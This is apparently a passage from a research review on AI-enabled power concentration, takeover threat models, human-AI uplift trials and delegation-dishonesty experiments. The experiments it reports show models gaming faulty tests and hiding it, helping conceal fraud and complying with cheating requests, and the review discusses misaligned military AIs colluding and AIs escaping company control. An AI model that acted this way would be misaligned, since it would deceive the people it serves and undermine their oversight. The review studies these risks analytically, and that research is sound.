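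Different people can exploit each of these weaknesses. Anyone who can type to a model can try to persuade it to ignore its restrictions. Retraining requires a service that allows it or a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which for a closed system only the developer's staff or someone who stole the model would have. The argument is strongest for a model's designers, who are in the best position to misuse it because they can remove any safeguard they put in.

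Some approaches might reduce the danger from AI without helping such people. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on strange or hostile inputs, which would block many attempts to manipulate it. Robustness doesn't itself direct the model towards anybody's goals, although a very robust model with the wrong goals would be hard to correct. Developers could also give AI goals with natural limits. An AI told to arrange an enjoyable evening has much less reason to accumulate power than one told to maximise pleasure.

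Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI keeps the goals its principal had at one time, from dynamic alignment, in which it follows those goals as they change. If a president took office meaning to respect the constitution and later decided to ignore it, a dynamically aligned army would follow the change of mind, while a statically aligned one might not. But a statically aligned army might also fail to follow a legitimate change, such as a new government's policies.

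An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, because it is assumed to be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. That would protect against a coup but make the AI less corrigible, since it would need to sometimes rightly refuse its operators. If its refusals are wrong, it is misaligned. Partial success could even lead to both misuse and misalignment. An AI might obey plotters well enough to carry out most of a coup, but not well enough to stay under their control.

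Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and base it on only a few techniques. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) criticises alignment research more broadly. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would give anyone, and that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, choosing a better technique will not remove the tradeoff.

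Measures outside the model seem to work better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that weaker competitive pressure, independent risk assessments, clear liability and checks on customers would probably reduce both dangers. The release of model weights is an exception, because publishing them gives more people a chance to misuse a model and makes safe deployment harder to ensure, but withholding them leaves a few actors in control of the most powerful systems.

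### Whether the two dangers are separate

*New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, lists two common objections to distinguishing takeovers by AI-backed people from takeovers by autonomous AI. One is that most takeovers will involve both people and AI seeking power, so observers won't be able to tell the two kinds apart at the time. The other is that it hardly matters who ends up in charge, because most of the value of the future is lost either way.

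The first complaint is well supported, because the soldiers and officials whom a plotter replaces with AI are also people who might notice that the AI had begun to act for itself. Secrecy adds to the risk. A plotter can't invite outsiders to test a secretly loyal model, which might, as Filan suggested, have hidden aims of its own. The three risk factors for coups that Davidson and colleagues identify, which are open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access, can therefore all make an AI takeover easier. Some people who expect alignment to fail go further and think that anyone who builds a superintelligence in order to rule is far more likely to die along with everyone else than to succeed.

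This argument depends on alignment being unsolved. If AI reliably does what its controllers intend, the plotter's trust is well placed and only the human danger remains. Davidson's scenario, in which a president loses the country to his own AI after the coup, requires alignment to look solved when it isn't. The dangers from humans and from AI are easiest to separate when people know how well alignment works, and plotters in a hurry are unlikely to know.

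Competition could lead to the same result without a plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that decision-makers everywhere will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. In a simple model of rival human-AI teams, two companies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge of its main decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other hands those decisions to AI and grows by 15 per cent. After 20 years the second company has 71 per cent of their combined size, and after 50 years it has 90 per cent, even if no manager at either company wanted machines in charge.

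Handing over control is also risky. Suppose the second company has a 4.3 per cent chance each year of losing control of its AI. If that destroyed the company, its average growth would fall to the first company's level, cancelling the advantage of handing over. But an AI that has escaped control might keep the factories and the money and go on growing. Competition would then still favour the company that handed over, because it selects for the team's resources, whether or not a person still commands them. After 20 years, the company's managers would have only a 42 per cent chance of still being in control of it.

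The model assumes that keeping people involved is a disadvantage, as some experiments have found, and that it will remain one. It also leaves out anything that could offset this disadvantage, such as laws requiring human approval, agreements between rivals, or customers who refuse to deal with a company that no person runs. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt such remedies. People might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them could use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, which would make them richer still. The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, so it is unclear whether laws could keep up.

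Armies may face the strongest pressure to rely on AI. Cotra expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against everyone else's. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, she thinks they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the AIs had different goals.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seek power. The argument is that economies, states and cultures have served people because they depended on people, and that they will stop once machines do everything better. The same loss of human leverage makes an AI-enabled coup possible. Rule by oligarchs who govern quietly while elections continue, as in Hadshar's scenario for 80,000 Hours, could be a stage on the way to gradual disempowerment. The oligarchs would still be in control, but if they competed with each other and delegated more and more to AI to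 keep up, they might lose control too, only later than everyone else.

Dangers that start with a person and dangers that start with an AI call for different precautions at first, because a court can restrain a president but not a badly trained model. The two become harder to separate as people hand more over to AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social conditions matter more for misuse than for a sudden AI takeover, because by then nobody could constrain the system. They add that a gradual takeover also depends heavily on those conditions.

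### The estimates

The most direct estimate of the danger from people using AI comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), which Forethought's newsletter also carried. It gives a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with the results of a simple model, which is itself based on more detailed gut estimates, and the author gives wide ranges.

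Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The author sees the most danger in an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI, or in the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government seem to account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. This fits Davidson's view that a coup would be harder for a company than for a president, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both arguments come from the same small circle of researchers.

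The 23 per cent figure is conditional on both assumptions. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both hold would put the overall probability at about 11.5 per cent, plus the chance of a similar outcome if either fails. Comparing the 23 per cent with an estimate of AI takeover doesn't show which is more likely, because assuming that alignment is solved rules out nearly all the worlds in which AI takes over.

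Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put many kinds of risk on one scale. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they claimed expertise in, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

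| Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimates for power centralisation and misalignment are far too close to rank the two risks. The 95 per cent interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, and it covers only the variation among experts. The experts expected precautions to help slightly more against misalignment, but Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so participants may have imagined quite different ones. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from it.

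The 18 per cent also covers more than the chance of a coup. The category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. On the same scale, an authoritarian takeover was "severe", one level lower, while global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule was catastrophic. An expert who expected AI to make a few companies rich while harming everyone else badly could give a high number and still think a takeover very unlikely. The category of dangerous capabilities combines misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the survey results don't show how much of the total comes from people and how much from autonomous AI.

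Such estimates may be too high. Participants were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited through two of their channels completed the survey. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for AI catastrophes by 2030, though they used a far stricter threshold, in one case 800 million deaths. However, the experts answered in autumn 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

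The 23 per cent estimate has a different weakness. One person produced it by adding up many small guesses, so any tendency to guess too high also adds up. Neither exercise can be checked against a record of similar events. Both are reasonable evidence that informed people consider a small-group takeover a serious possibility, about as serious as misalignment. They don't justify a government spending twice as much on one risk as on the other, and a change of a few points in either estimate should not alter anybody's plans.

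The reasons behind expert estimates may be more useful than the estimates themselves. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. The paper compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82 per cent contradicted each other. The two sides mostly agreed about current facts and what would be bad, but differed over forecasts and what causes what.

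In one example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that keeps modifying itself. LeCun thinks defences will improve along with attacks, and that a personal AI assistant will filter out attempts at persuasion much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. Someone could accept that last claim and still fear autonomous AI. If true, it would greatly weaken the argument that a company could take power by being ahead, but the spread of breakthroughs would do little to stop a president whose army already obeys him.

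## Experiments on how much AI raises what people can do

Arguments that a small group could take power with AI assume that AI would make the group far more capable. Researchers can't test this by staging a coup, but they have measured what AI adds when people classify images, write code or answer questions about biology. Most of these studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, which measures augmentation. Measuring synergy, meaning whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, also requires testing the AI alone, and few studies do this. If a doctor diagnoses 60 per cent of cases correctly, an AI 80 per cent, and the doctor using the AI 72 per cent, the doctor has gained 12 percentage points, but the pair does 8 points worse than the AI alone.

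### The average effect

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI in a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. On average, people did better with AI. In the 171 comparisons that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

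Both results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group) and corrected for small samples. This puts minutes saved and questions answered on one scale. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The √2 appears because the difference between two randomly chosen people's scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score.

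The effect size (g) for augmentation was 0.53, so a randomly chosen person with AI does better than one without it about 65 per cent of the time. For synergy, g was −0.35, so the team does better than the stronger of the person or the AI working alone only about 40 per cent of the time. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of non-generative AI, gave similar results.

| | Augmentation | Synergy |
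|---|---|---|
| 2024 meta-analysis | 0.64 (wins 67% of the time) | −0.23 (wins 44%) |
| 2026 meta-analysis | 0.53 (wins 65%) | −0.35 (wins 40%) |

The two collections share hardly any experiments, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one type of AI. The tasks and participants changed along with the technology, so the table doesn't show that AI has become less helpful.

A gain of 0.53 standard deviations matters more for rare abilities than for common ones. If everybody's score rose by that much, about five in 1,000 people could do a task that only one in 1,000 could do unaided. This assumes that the most able people gain as much as everyone else, and some experiments suggest they don't.

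The averages are a poor guide to any particular job, because about 93 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Reported gains from AI were also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Subtracting one average from the other would be meaningless, because the synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments and the augmentation figure from 451. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the experiments with unusual results, augmentation fell to 0.45 and synergy moved to −0.20, but neither changed sign.

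The method is new and also needs checking, because AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from another developer agreed with 90 per cent of the sampled decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers. The collection includes only peer-reviewed work, which keeps out weak studies but also much of the research on recent models.

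### A reason to step aside

The benefit of pairing a person with an AI depends largely on which does better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. They note that teams in those studies did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 collection, people gained most from AI where the AI alone did better than the person alone. So AI tends to help people most on tasks where they have least to add.

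Human review that improves an AI's accuracy can reduce the accuracy of a better AI. In an invented example, a reviewer catches every mistake an AI makes but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct decisions. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the review raises accuracy to 95.5 per cent. If a better model is right 98 per cent of the time, the same review lowers accuracy to 95.1 per cent. Real reviewers also miss mistakes, so their review would start to do harm at a lower level of AI accuracy.

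Anyone who cares only about the score then has a reason to stop reviewing. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that competition would push people out of decisions, and these experiments suggest that some of the pressure could come from companies simply noticing that their results improve when staff stop intervening.

Many users won't notice, because they can see that they do better with AI than they did before, but rarely see how the AI would have done alone. Researchers seldom test this either, and fewer than one in eleven of the comparisons in the 2026 meta-analysis included the AI alone. The pressure should therefore be greatest in places that measure results constantly, such as trading or online sales, and weaker in a finance ministry, where there is no correct budget to compare against.

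An average score also counts all mistakes equally. If the 2 per cent that the better model gets wrong includes a payment that bankrupts a bank, the human reviewer may be worth keeping. For the same reason, a law requiring human review of decisions could be worth some lost accuracy. The scores in these experiments also don't measure whether a decision still serves the aims of the person nominally making it.

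People might also stay involved in the work without lowering its quality. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results on both measures when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. But with the work divided this way, no person checks the AI's part unless someone adds that step.

Berger and colleagues think the design of the experiments makes people look worse at working with AI than they could be. The typical study in the 2024 collection gave participants a single session with about 30 cases and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with this feedback. Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Explanations may mostly make people trust the AI more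 until they can check whether its reasons are good.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals. This improves the team's score partly because the person's own judgement decides the outcome less often.

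### Can beginners do what they couldn't before?

Improving someone's work is different from letting them do something they couldn't do before. By 2025, AI systems had started to beat biology experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Governments and AI companies wanted to know whether a beginner could use such knowledge to gain dangerous skills.

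Three trials compared people's results with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology that people can do at a computer. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the third trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the American research organisation RAND. Most comparisons were between different people, but ten participants in the computer-based biology trial alternated between working with AI and without it.

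| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Laboratory work | Biology questions and computing tasks | Cybersecurity challenges |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 157 people in several skill tiers |
| Random assignment | Yes | For some participants | Yes |
| Models | Mid-2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Success with AI and without | 5.2% and 6.6% | About 17% and 5% | No statistically significant difference |

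In the laboratory trial, participants worked for eight weeks with no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of its 77 members completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

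The trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hurt a little or helped a good deal. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, participants with AI reached the step more often than those without. These are far from 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

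Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills that people can't learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step at the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed that step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and that the models had often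 given wrong advice. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

The higher figure may overstate what beginners can do, because people who planned well may also have had better manual skills. But bad advice is a much less lasting obstacle than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect later trials to find more uplift. Such trials are slow, however. The first ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

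*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a smaller trial with only ten participants, too few to measure much. It argues that AI systems change so quickly that a measurement of how much one of them helps is soon out of date, so researchers would do better to study how the help succeeds or fails. It also points out that groups and institutions can gain from AI in ways that tests of individuals miss. The novices in the larger laboratory trial all worked alone, so they could not divide the work or correct each other.

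Results were very different when the whole task took place on a screen. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 to just over 17 per cent, roughly a factor of three and a half, which is still a large effect. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

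Both groups were badly overconfident. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people without it. Someone planning an attack would presumably also struggle to tell a sound plan from a hopeless one. About 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. They may have found the safeguards easy to avoid, or they may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

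This trial also shows that human involvement can lower scores. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25 per cent and the models alone scored 49 per cent. On another, the scores were 42 and 61 per cent. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent, so even beginners can add something on some tasks. A few participants had found some of those questions posted online, which may have raised their scores.

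In the cybersecurity trial, participants struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges. Months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They compared AI agents with human performance and found that the systems available in April 2026 put offensive skills within reach of far more people, including those without special expertise.

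The models had improved, and the agents could do the work themselves instead of explaining to someone else how to do it. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, and it was not a second randomised trial. Still, beginners who rely on advice are limited by what they can understand, and handing the job to an agent mostly removes that limit. The failure of AI advice in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what a novice can do with an agent now.

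Trials are better evidence of what AI adds than reports of real attacks, because trials have a comparison group. But the laboratory trial limited participants to four-hour sessions and barred them from asking other people for help. A determined attacker could practise for longer and recruit someone with the skills they lack.

### Who gains most

Field experiments have found that AI helps weaker people most in some cases and stronger people most in others. The first pattern narrows the gaps between people who have AI, while the second widens them and makes the elite that worried Vinge's reviewer more plausible.

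*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. The workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, while the best workers gained little speed and lost a little quality. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. The adviser had no effect on average, because businesses that were already doing well improved and struggling ones did worse.

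The difference seems to depend on how much judgement the AI leaves to its user. A support worker could send a suggested reply almost unchanged, and the suggestions reflected what the company's best workers already did. A business owner had to decide what to ask, which advice to follow and how to carry it out. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, where good advice is more difficult to give and to use.

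A hacking contest offers weaker evidence for this explanation. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams completed more challenges overall. But experienced teams accounted for the gains, and less skilled teams did worse with AI than without it, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Teams seem to have chosen whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways, and Hack The Box has a commercial interest because it sells training.

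The AI company Anthropic ran an exercise that at first seemed to show the reverse. According to its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, it gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, and Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

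Six teams are too few to establish that. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck. No team worked without AI, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, which suggests a huge gain for everyone, but they didn't observe anyone doing it that way.

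Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September with five teams, and the specialists did slightly better. But graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing small technical problems and steering the model away from them. In one case, they saw that two parts of a design would interfere with each other, which the model had not mentioned. In Anthropic's wider tests, users who knew how to challenge the model also caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors forward.

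Expertise therefore still helps, but in these exercises it helped mainly with catching the model's mistakes, and that advantage should shrink as models make fewer of them. A gap would remain between people who have the strongest models and people who don't. The generalists did about as well as specialists only because Anthropic gave them its best model and a partner who knew how to use it, and a specialist without either might not have kept up. Seven of the nine respondents from the September exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

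## Experiments on how AI changes the conduct and judgement of its user

AI can change what people try to do as well as what they are able to do. Someone who would never falsify a report themselves might let an AI do it, and someone who consults an AI every day might gradually stop forming opinions without it. Researchers have tested both possibilities on volunteers. The experiments on cheating are relevant to cases where a corrupt user has an obedient AI, while those on flattery, hidden aims and bad advice are relevant to cases where the AI steers its user.

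### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls and received one US cent for every point reported. Honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, while ten reported sixes earned 60. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to have a machine report them. Of those using a machine, some wrote a rule for what it should report after each possible roll. Others chose examples for it to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

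| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose the machine's training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same. About half chose to delegate whichever method they were offered, so people didn't seek out the vaguer methods, but those who delegated cheated more when the method was vague.

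The dial may exaggerate the dishonesty, because anyone who chose a middle position counted as a partial cheat and might have meant something less definite. However, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated fully. At least a quarter of the whole group therefore asked for maximum profit, while only one in twenty people cheated at all when reporting alone.

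Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. The lie is hard to ignore when a person writes a rule that turns a two into a six, but turning a dial towards profit lets them seek the money without explicitly telling the machine to lie.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation, but vague instructions can't account for all of it. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent even among people who had to spell out every false number, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the reporting seems to make cheating easier even when the instruction is clear. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the evidence for the psychological explanation comes almost entirely from how people behaved.

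If handing over the act is what matters, a human helper might have the same effect as a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask for more of it from machines. In a later version about tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically reliable difference.

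Human agents complied with requests to cheat far less often than AI agents did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for following them. The Max Planck Institute reports that these people complied with 42 per cent of the requests for full cheating, while OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent. The result was similar when each kind of agent received instructions meant for the other, so subtle differences in wording don't explain the gap. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

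The tax study made cheating more like a real offence. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, against 61 per cent for GPT-4. A person who receives such a request has to do the lying, and may refuse even if refusal costs money. A machine bears no such cost. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, called the two effects together "an explosive combination" in the Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?*

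In this experiment, 58 per cent of the human agents did not carry out a request to cheat by a few cents. This is the first measured refusal rate that bears on the argument about a ruler's helpers, which used an invented rate of 5 per cent. Using the measured rate in a calculation about coups would be a mistake, because the agents were strangers working for strangers, had no commander to fear or career to lose, and were refusing something trivial. The experiment does support the calculation's underlying assumption that human helpers block some bad requests that an obedient machine would carry out. If 25 people in 100 asked for the maximum, human agents would carry out about 10 of the requests and GPT-4 about 23. People will probably also delegate more often when a helper costs almost nothing.

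### What might restrain the machine, or the person

Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models refuse. They added a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting, either in the system instructions, which the operator writes, or at the end of the participant's request. Most versions reduced cheating. The flat prohibition at the end of the request worked best. In the tax study, the statement that misreporting is dishonest made no measurable difference when it was in the system instructions.

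This is discouraging, because nobody can write a separate prohibition for every way to cheat. The software's operator also has to want the prohibition, and a corrupt minister who controls the ministry's system would leave it out.

Changing how people give instructions looks more promising. Honesty was five times as common among people who wrote explicit rules as among people who set the dial. A ministry could require officials to state which payments an AI may delay and on what grounds, so that nobody can just ask it to manage spending in the government's interest. But this would make AI agents less useful. The more autonomous an agent is, the more its user gives it only a broad goal, as people did when they set the dial.

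Köbis and colleagues also suggest leaving people free to do the work themselves. After trying both, 74 per cent of participants in the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. But reporting a die roll takes seconds, and an executive with a week's work to hand over has a much stronger reason to delegate.

A person may not need to tell an agent to be dishonest if they can choose one that already is. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Similarly, a minister could try several models and keep the one that raises the fewest objections.

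These experiments suggest that a minister can act corruptly through an AI adviser without a clear plan. The minister might ask for a budget that improves the party's chances, never mention opposition regions, and approve a list of delayed payments without asking how the AI chose them. The minister and the AI would still have departed from what parliament authorised, but an investigator who read the minister's instructions might find nothing incriminating.

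### Newer models

These studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have repeated them directly with models from late 2026. Two related experiments suggest that the results now depend heavily on the model.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where a company's AI, told to protect profits, could help hide fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven of those did so every time. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 98 per cent of the requests to cheat at dice, so a model's willingness to help with petty dishonesty is a poor guide to how it responds to serious crime. The researchers developed the scenario on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may work best on similar models.

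*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined what models do when they can't reach their goal honestly. In September and October 2026, the researchers gave five models coding tasks with a faulty test that contradicted the rest of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradiction in 238. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. When these three cheated, they clearly explained the contradiction to the user only 27 per cent of the time.

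That experiment tests what models do when given only a goal, with no request to cheat, so it doesn't measure obedience to a dishonest person. It still bears on whether delegating makes cheating morally easier for the user. Some models may give a user who asks only for success a dishonest result without telling them, while others report that the goal is impossible, and the user then has to decide openly whether to cheat. Finding out whether current models refuse requests to help with a power grab would need separate tests.

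### Advisers that agree with their users

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophantic AI pushes people further in the direction they already lean, as many researchers expected. The study involved 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, from dividing money with a stranger to forecasting the stock market. Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after chatting with an AI for a few minutes.

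In one task, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger. If the AI flattered them into going further, those who leaned towards generosity would give more and those who leaned towards keeping the money would give less, so the gap between the two groups would be wider among people who had talked to the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann described this task and the others to 249 researchers, and 82.3 per cent predicted a wider gap.

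The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it tended to flatter in all 30 tasks. But the gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations on average, with clear narrowing in ten tasks and clear widening in only one.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to be more sycophantic, which was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument. It narrowed the gap less than the ordinary version did, and its users ended up about as far apart as people who had no AI. Flattery therefore pushed people apart, but ordinary models seem to offset this by mentioning things the user had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain that means a random person with AI would outscore one without it about 53 per cent of the time.

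The experiment is strong evidence against the simplest fear about sycophancy. It compared people with and without AI, used real money in most tasks, and covered many decisions that the researchers had not picked to produce a particular result. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models. They found that the model in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average, and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

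A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, though. There is no correct amount to send to a stranger, yet people also became more confident in decisions of that kind after talking to the AI. If every official in a ministry consulted the same model, they might agree more and hold their views more firmly without judging any better. The result also means that a three-minute chat can move people away from their first inclination, which is good when the adviser is honest but would also help a dishonest adviser mislead them.

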